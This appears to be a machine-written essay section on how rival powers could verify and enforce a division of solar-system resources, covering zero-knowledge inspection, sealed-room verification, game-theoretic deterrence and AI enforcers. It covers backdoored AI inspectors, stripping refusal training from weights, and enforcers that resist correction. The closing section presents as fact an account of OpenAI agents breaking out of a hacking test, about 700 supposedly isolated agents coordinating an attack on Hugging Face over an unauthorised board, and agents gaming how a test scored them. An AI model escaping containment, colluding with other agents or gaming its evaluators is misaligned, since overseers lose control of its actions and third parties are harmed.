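Governments would prefer an inspector that saw everything and reported only whether the other side had kept the agreement. In the 1990s, engineers from the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed devices that measured the plutonium in a sealed container, kept the measurements inside the device, and showed the inspector only a green or red light.

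A more recent method checks a warhead without even recording the secret. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues described it in 2016 in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The host first loads a set of detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's neutron image. The inspector then fires neutrons through the object under test. If the object matches the genuine warhead, the image and its negative add up to a uniform pattern, which carries no information about the design. They demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

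Researchers have designed similar checks for computers that don't require either side to trust the other's chips:

1. Devices on the cables copy the data that enters and leaves the machines.
2. The owner stores the copies and gives the inspector a short fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data but would change if the owner altered it.
3. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the owner has to produce them.
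4. Computers in a sealed room repeat the recorded work and compare the results.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed in advance leaves the room.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes this arrangement. The inspector relies on the sealed room to give an accurate answer, and the owner relies on it to reveal nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the devices on the cables. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes starting with sealed rooms and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if those improve enough.

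Random sampling keeps inspection manageable. If one record in a hundred hides forbidden work, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling could also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. Proving what an AI model did can take about a million times as much computing as the original work, but if the owner had to prove only one output in a billion, the proofs would add only 0.1% to the original computing.

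The hardware is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building with one rack of Nvidia chips. A LessWrong commenter on MIRI's overview objected that repeating work exactly is much harder than the plan implies. Every program, chip driver and data pipeline has to behave identically each time, and a software update can break this without anyone noticing. If honest owners often failed the test, the inspector could learn very little from a failure.

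AI could extend yes-or-no inspection to questions that need judgement. The neutron test can tell whether two objects match, but not whether an unfamiliar machine on Mercury is meant to dig or to fight. An AI inspector could study the machine's blueprints, watch it at work and then answer yes or no. This is only a proposal, and no one has shown that an AI could reliably judge machines built by a cleverer opponent.

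An inspector who can choose the questions can learn a lot from one-word answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find one location among a million. The rivals would have to agree on a fixed list of questions in advance, such as whether total collector area stayed below the quota, and rule out questions about particular places.

### When inspection shows where to strike

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states spend so much on weapons instead of agreeing to limit them because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They found this problem in the arms competition between the great powers after the First World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to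 eavesdrop on the country's security services.

The first example of A and B shows how monitoring can fail. War is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose they have agreed on shares of 0.60 and 0.40. B would get 0.50 by cheating undetected, but if A caught it, there would be war. If inspection catches cheating with probability m, cheating is worth 0.50 − 0.25m to B on average, so B keeps the agreement only if m is at least 0.4.

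Inspection also shows A where to aim. Suppose complete inspection (m = 1) would raise A's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and partial inspection by a proportionate amount. War is then worth 0.50 + 0.3m to A, which attacks once m exceeds a third. Keeping B honest requires an m of at least 0.4, which would therefore tempt A to attack. If complete inspection added only 20 points, any m between 0.4 and 0.5 would preserve the peace.

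An AI inspector could loosen this constraint by separating the two kinds of information. If it passed on only a tenth of what A needed for targeting, complete inspection would raise A's chance of winning by 3 percentage points instead of 30. War would then be worth 0.53 to A, still less than its share of 0.60. In laboratories, data centres and factories, an AI inspector that answered only yes or no could therefore make agreements possible where human inspectors could not. Scher and colleagues, whose plan would rely on inspectors at first, list possible leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

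AI couldn't limit what telescopes reveal, because each side would own its own and see the raw images. A telescope that showed A how much heat B's factories gave off would also show A where they were. B could build decoys or keep moving its machines, but then A couldn't count them reliably. Losing this secrecy may matter little in space, because a rival would probably find a large factory anyway. Inspecting the factory would reveal more, such as how thick its armour was or whether it had spare parts.

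### Catching a cheat in time

Detecting a cheat helps only if the other side can respond before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. Plan A estimates that 1.5% of chips could escape detection. Suppose A hides industry equal to 1.5% of B's, and B's industry stays the same size. A's hidden industry catches up after about six doublings (log₂(1/0.015) ≈ 6). B has about six years to respond if A's hidden industry doubles every year, and about six months if it doubles every month.

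Now suppose that the hidden factory is on Mercury. B's telescopes take three months to notice it, the government takes another month to decide what to do, and the cheapest route to Mercury takes three and a half months. The total is seven and a half months:

| Hidden industry doubles every | Growth before B's craft arrive | Size compared with B's industry |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.5 times | 2.3% |
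| Month | 181 times | 270% |

With yearly doubling, B could have waited several more years, but with monthly doubling, the craft would meet an industry almost three times the size of B's. If continuous AI analysis had let B notice and decide at once, the hidden industry would have reached only about 17% of the size of B's. But the lowest-energy route to Mercury opens only about every 116 days, so a craft that just missed it could still arrive after A had caught up.

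If better telescopes let B spot hidden industry at 0.1% of the size of B's own industry instead of 1.5%, B would see it only four doublings earlier, which is four years in the slow case and four months in the fast one. If growth were fast, agreeing in advance on how to respond or stationing craft near Mercury would save more time than better telescopes.

Speed also makes mistakes more dangerous. A government with a month to respond can send another probe or ask for an explanation, but one with only days might have to act on an AI system's judgement that a warm patch on an asteroid was a factory. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reply to the scenario, objects that Plan A describes in detail how the US and China would watch each other but contains no real procedures for making decisions. A division of the solar system would have the same gap unless the treaty set out who judges the evidence,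 how long the accused has to reply and what happens if the two sides disagree. An inspector that answered only "no" would make disputes harder to settle, because A would have nothing to show its allies and B nothing specific to rebut.

### Trusting a rival's inspector

An AI inspector built by A could secretly report B's weak points to A, or falsely accuse B to give A an excuse for war. B could not rule this out by testing the inspector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a trigger in a model that nobody can find by testing the model's answers. If A used an inspector built by B instead, a hidden trigger could make it approve whatever B did.

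The sealed-room designs do not require one inspector that both sides trust. A could supply the machine and be sure of how it reached its answer, while B controlled the walls, the power and the single channel for that answer. B would have to keep or destroy the machine afterwards so that A could not recover B's secrets from it. Each side could also run its own inspector on the same evidence and call in people if the answers differed. That would catch a rigged inspector, but perhaps not an error that both had learned from the same training data.

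Distance makes a division harder to verify. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers putting an AI monitor on every probe that leaves for other stars, because nobody could later catch and punish a cheat. Even inside the solar system, a factory's owner could spend years alone with a monitor and might take it apart. Seals and frequent signals would make tampering harder to hide, and rivals could treat silence as a breach. But solar storms and broken antennas also cause silence, and a rival that wanted a war could jam the signals and claim a breach.

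Countries without their own inspectors would have to take someone else's word that the division was being kept. Plan A would offer other governments a share of the benefits for joining as observers with little real say. These observers would rely on the US and China to tell them whether the two were keeping their agreement, and those two governments would have the most reason to hide a change to it. If the two agreed to raise both their quotas, each could pass the other's inspection while using sunlight that the treaty had reserved for everyone else.

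## Whether AI could make promises binding

Perfect inspection would let B see that A had broken the division, but it would not make A stop. B also needs something that makes breaking the division a bad choice for A, and this is hardest to arrange once A is too strong for B to hurt.

In the earlier example of a rising power, the prize yields 1 unit a year and is worth 10 units in total. Suppose A and B have split it into shares worth 5 each, and A then gains a decisive strategic advantage. A could now take B's share without losses. A's promise to leave B alone is believable only if A would lose more than 5 by breaking it, or no longer has the power to break it. The penalty must also not depend on B, which may be helpless by then.

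### Growing in step

One answer is to stop either side from gaining such a lead. Moorhouse suggests in his Forethought paper on early deals that the two sides could expand in agreed proportions, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast or tried to grab a larger share. They would then rely on a long series of small promises, and each could punish a small breach while it was still strong enough to do so.

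Moorhouse gives three conditions for this to work. Each side must be able to see the other's resources and weapons well enough, no single breach may be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation. Game theorists can state the last condition exactly. Let c be what a side receives each year while both keep the agreement, d what it receives in a year when it cheats, and p what it receives each year once the other side has responded. If next year's yield counts for δ times as much as this year's, keeping the agreement pays when:

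c ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ d + δ × p ÷ (1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − p)

Suppose each side receives 0.5 a year under the agreement. If one side cheats, it receives 0.7 in the first year, and then both sides race and receive 0.3 a year each. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. With the earlier δ of 0.9, keeping it is worth 5 to A and cheating is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4.

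The same numbers show why the other two conditions matter. If B took seven years to notice, A would collect 0.7 in each of those years and cheating would be worth 5.09. If cheating also gave A a chance of taking the whole prize from the second year on, A would gain by cheating once that chance exceeded about 25%. Patience makes little difference, because even an A that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if the chance exceeded 29%.

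Patience may be the easiest condition to meet while industry is growing. If the yield doubled every year, next year's yield would count for 1.8 times as much as this year's, even after the discount. But fast growth also leaves less time to notice and answer a breach, as with the hidden factory on Mercury.

B also has to choose how harshly to respond to apparent cheating, because it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that in one year out of twenty, B wrongly concludes that A has cheated. If B always responds with a permanent race, the agreement is worth 4.38 to A instead of 5. If the race lasts two years and both sides then return to the agreement, it is worth 4.84. That is still more than the 4.74 A would get by cheating, so the shorter race deters A while losing less to B's mistakes.

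Moorhouse compares the idea to the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons and relied on satellites and inspections. Missiles don't copy themselves, however, and he worries that one side could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

### AI systems that enforce the terms

AI might also let an actor bind itself to a promise. Moorhouse describes two ways to do this. In one, each side gives an AI system authority to retaliate against a breach, even if retaliating would no longer benefit that side. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand, which could order a nuclear launch after an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could instead answer a small breach with a small response.

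In the other, A gives an AI system the power to damage A's own industry if A breaks the deal, and B inspects the system to check that it would do so. A would hold 10 units if it seized everything, so the system would have to destroy more than half of A's holdings to make the seizure worse than keeping 5. If the treaty had given A 80% of the prize, destroying a little over a fifth would be enough. An agreement that gives the stronger side more is therefore easier to enforce, as well as easier to sign.

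Like a swarm after an attack, A's industry could also grow back. If its machines doubled in number every month, losing 90% of them would delay A by 3.3 months. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that delay would reduce the value of the prize to A by only about 3%. Destroying the machines once would therefore not deter A. The enforcer would need lasting control over something A could not rebuild without, such as its mines or the AI systems that run its factories.

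Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that AI enforcement could last. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

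The people who write a treaty leave only its text, and their successors argue about what it meant. An AI institution could store an entire mind that had discussed thousands of hard cases with both sides, and start a fresh copy of it to judge each new dispute. Each copy would have no experience since the signing, so it would have had little chance to drift from its original goals. The institution could also give several copies the facts in different orders and follow the majority. If each copy independently made a mistake 1% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting removes only random mistakes, however, so it would not help if every copy had misunderstood the treaty from the start.

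AI could also do the work that institutions now entrust to soldiers and officials, who can change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, because a dominant institution could forbid stronger systems. But while A and B still have their own armies and laboratories, no institution is dominant, and an enforcer has to withstand the best AI that either of them can build.

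Even if both sides want an enforcer, three problems remain. B must know what the enforcer would do in a crisis that has never happened. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests testing it in many simulated crises and reading its internal computations, for example to see whether it was trying to tell a test from a real case. Tests could miss a hidden trigger in the enforcer, just as they could in a rival's inspector. Reading the computations might reveal the trigger, but nobody knows how readable advanced systems will be.

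Another problem is that A could tamper with its system after training. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Even after inspecting the original training, B would therefore need evidence that A had not altered the system since. A could also leave the system unaltered and feed it false evidence that B had attacked. The closest existing device is a lock on American nuclear weapons, which stops a rogue officer from firing them without authorisation but doesn't restrain the government that holds the codes.

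A could also replace the enforcer, keeping its promise about today's AI while building a successor that had promised nothing. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system refuses to help build the next one unless the next one will keep the same promise. If each replacement had a 99% chance of preserving the promise, the promise would have about a 60% chance of surviving fifty replacements. At one replacement every three months, fifty would take twelve and a half years. A could also get around the rule through inventions, because a weapon that AI helped to design works without the AI.

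AI developers usually want to be able to correct a system's mistakes, but a system that resists changes to its promises also resists those corrections. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. An enforcer for the solar system could accept any amendment that both sides had approved and reject all others. This would protect B from A, but countries outside the treaty would have no way to change it.

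### Sharing the enforcer, or staying exposed

The rivals could build an enforcer together, so that neither has to trust the other's. Moorhouse imagines the US and China creating an impartial army run by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. Clifton describes a similar idea, called a "value handshake", in which AI systems with different goals build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists two steps for creating any such institution: giving an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, then giving it enough power to do so.

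The shared army could deter A even if it were weaker than A. Suppose the prize is worth 10 units and the treaty gives A 6, but A later holds 90% of the two sides' combined forces. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces and A loses 1 unit by fighting, attacking is worth 9 − 1 = 8 units to A, so it attacks. If the shared army is a third as strong as A and fights on B's side, A's chance of winning falls to 69% and attacking is worth 5.9 units, so A does better by keeping the treaty. The army would have to grow as A grew, so it would need its own factories or a fixed claim on everyone else's.

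A captured enforcer would be worse than none. If A took control of the army in this example, its chance of winning would rise to 92%. Moorhouse thinks this danger has helped make a world police force unworkable, because control of it would be the biggest prize in politics. He hopes AI enforcers would be harder to corrupt than people, because both sides would design their motives and could check them. But an engineer who hid a trigger in the design could take control of the whole army at once.

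Merging is more gradual. The members of the European Union gave common institutions control over trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Moorhouse notes a proposal by Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. If neither side had a complete AI industry of its own, a side that broke away would first have to rebuild the parts it lacked. Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 shows that members can still leave, though at a cost.

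Rivals can also protect a deal by staying vulnerable to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences so that neither country could expect to attack the other and escape retaliation. In space, each side might leave its refineries and collectors unarmoured and within the other's reach. The weapons for retaliation would have to stay safe, because a rival that could destroy them by surprise would gain by striking first. The US withdrew from the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Such notice would do little to protect B if A's industry could double six times before the notice period ended.

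Smaller promises are also easier to keep. A treaty could cover only the Moon and the nearest asteroids, or only the resources that the two sides expected to use within 20 years. Each side would then gain less by breaking it, so a smaller penalty would be enough. But a fixed end date undermines the agreement. In the final year, A receives 0.7 by cheating and 0.5 by keeping the agreement, and B has no later year in which to respond. Both sides therefore expect cheating in the final year, which removes the reason to comply the year before, and so on back to the first year.

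An uncertain end date avoids this. With the same yields and discount as before, if the treaty came up for renewal every year, both sides would keep it as long as they thought the chance of renewal was at least 56%. A treaty could also renew automatically unless one side objected. This doesn't help if A expects to become dominant next year, but it could keep a division in place while neither side was close to dominance.

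### Restraint by a leader

These devices only work if the rivals cooperate, but a country that was about to pull ahead might have to reassure the others alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling". They want to avert a preventive war against the US, but don't claim that restraint is the best way to do it.

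A leader could not prove that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive leader would make the same one. The aggressive leader gains even more from avoiding a preventive war, since it can dominate its rivals afterwards. Public promises might not be enough either, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. In the model, a public promise restrains an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance.

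All the proposed measures face two problems. Penalties that look large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The leading country's aims can also change, either because a new government takes office or because power changes the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest first suggest steps that need no technical breakthrough. The US could hold regular talks with its rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, and appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one. They doubt that any single step would be enough, but think several together might be. They also warn that some could backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons would be a sign that such weapons were coming.

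They also describe three stronger devices, which they consider speculative:

| Device | How it works | What favours it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The leader keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely; the host can destroy them if the leader attacks | The leader can use the chips while they remain hostage | The chips may be worth less than dominance, or the leader may seize them |
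| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Protects the leader without threatening others | Someone may fool the sensors, or the leader may keep ordinary weapons as well |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike triggers a lock on the leader's own data centres or weapons | The punishment needs no decision by anyone | A false alarm could disarm the leader, which could also build new systems without the lock |

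Automatic punishment has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party formally reported that Iran was violating the agreement, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China rejected the step as invalid, so even an automatic rule depended on governments to carry it out.

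Active shields would be more reliable if the condition for firing were simple. A weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war, so Patell and Guest suggest missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory. In space, a missile could disable itself outside its owner's orbits. But a laser with the same restriction could still destroy collectors millions of kilometres away.

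Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the US will gain a decisive advantage and would use it against them. Making it credible is much easier under the uncertainty they consider realistic, in which rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the US will get it, or that the US would use it against them.

In the earlier example, a suspicious B attacks once it puts the chance of losing everything from next year on above 22%. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would then get it and an 80% chance that A would then use it. The combined chance is 24%, so B attacks. If A's measures lower the chance that A would use it to 50%, the combined chance falls to 15% and B stays at peace. If B were sure that A would get a decisive advantage, A would have to lower the chance of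 using it to 22% to prevent an attack.

The promise covers much less than a division of the solar system. A leader could respect every border on Earth and still take all of Mercury, so the promise would do little to reassure a rival that valued resources linearly.

### When the power to bind starts a war

A technology that lets actors make binding promises also lets them make binding demands. Patell and Guest quote Schelling's remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the original example, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75 to war. If A irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 0.74, B can accept 0.26 or fight a war worth 0.25 to it, so B accepts. If B commits first, it can hold A to 0.51. Each side gets 0.23 more if it commits first than if the other does.

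If both sides commit before learning what the other has done, they go to war, but the risk may still look worth taking. Suppose two uncommitted sides would settle in the middle, which gives A 0.625. If B is uncommitted, A gains 0.115 by committing. If B has already committed, A loses only 0.01 by committing, because it gets 0.50 from war instead of the 0.51 that B would have left it. A therefore does better by committing unless it is more than 92% sure that B has already done so, and the same is true of B.

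Actors who understand the advantage of committing early may do so before they have thought carefully or learned what others want. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, named this the commitment races problem. AI could shorten these races. A government might need years to convince a rival that it would never back down, while an AI system might do it by showing its program. Clifton stresses that more credible commitments don't solve the problem, because actors still have to choose theirs without knowing everyone else's.

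Threats could also become more common. A government seldom threatens to destroy a rival's collectors over a small dispute, because the rival knows the government would probably not do it. An AI system built to carry out the threat would remove that doubt. If the rival had built a system that never gave in to threats, that system would refuse and the first would carry out its threat.

One reply is to make commitments conditional. A could commit to demanding 0.74 unless B had committed to an incompatible demand, in which case both would go to an agreed arbitrator. Clifton describes a series of such rules, in which each level of bargaining takes over if the previous one fails. The rivals could still disagree about the arbitrator, and a safe fallback might encourage both to make extreme demands first.

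Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, address that temptation. Suppose A and B agree that if their AI negotiators make incompatible demands, they will hold a lottery instead of fighting. The lottery gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, and both prefer it to war. If the negotiators knew that failure had become less harmful, they would demand more and fail more often. Each side therefore builds its negotiator to bargain exactly as it would if failure still meant war. The talks then fail no more often than before, and each failure does less harm.

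Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A's AI system would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as running computer simulations of clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat against A's cities. A blackmailer could then get the same effect by threatening the harmless act, and if bargaining broke down, the blackmailer would run the simulations instead of attacking the cities.

Both ideas depend on the commitments they are meant to make safer. B must believe that A's negotiator is ignoring the lottery, and the loser of the lottery must accept the result. Clifton notes that safe Pareto improvements, in the form he cites, need strong abilities both to commit and to disclose. Other precautions need less technology. Developers could train AI systems to put off irrevocable commitments, and the systems' overseers could have instructions about which kinds of reasoning to discourage.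 Rivals could also agree to switch on their enforcement systems at the moment they signed a division, so that neither could use its system to dictate the terms.

### AI systems and diplomacy in late 2026

AI systems are not yet reliable enough to make promises binding. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that making AI reliably refuse certain requests was an unsolved technical problem. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was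 authorised to do.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test would score them. An enforcement system that did the same might look for whatever made its inspectors report success. It would also control weapons, so exceeding its authority even once could start the war it was meant to prevent.

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far only about safety. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", or SI. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up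 the incident channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

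Patell and Guest would count such statements as cheap talk, since governments give up nothing by making them, but they also think regular talks build the channels through which governments can later negotiate commitments that require sacrifices. Neither the warning channel nor the exchange of testing methods limits how fast either country can grow. Bessent said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

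The understanding reached in Shenzhen would also rule out some of the devices described above. An AI system that retaliated automatically, or an army run by AI, would take major military action without human approval. If a person had to approve each response, the promise would again depend on what that person wanted at the time. Washington and Beijing would have to make an exception for enforcement, or limit AI enforcers to nonmilitary penalties such as cutting off computing power or withholding energy.
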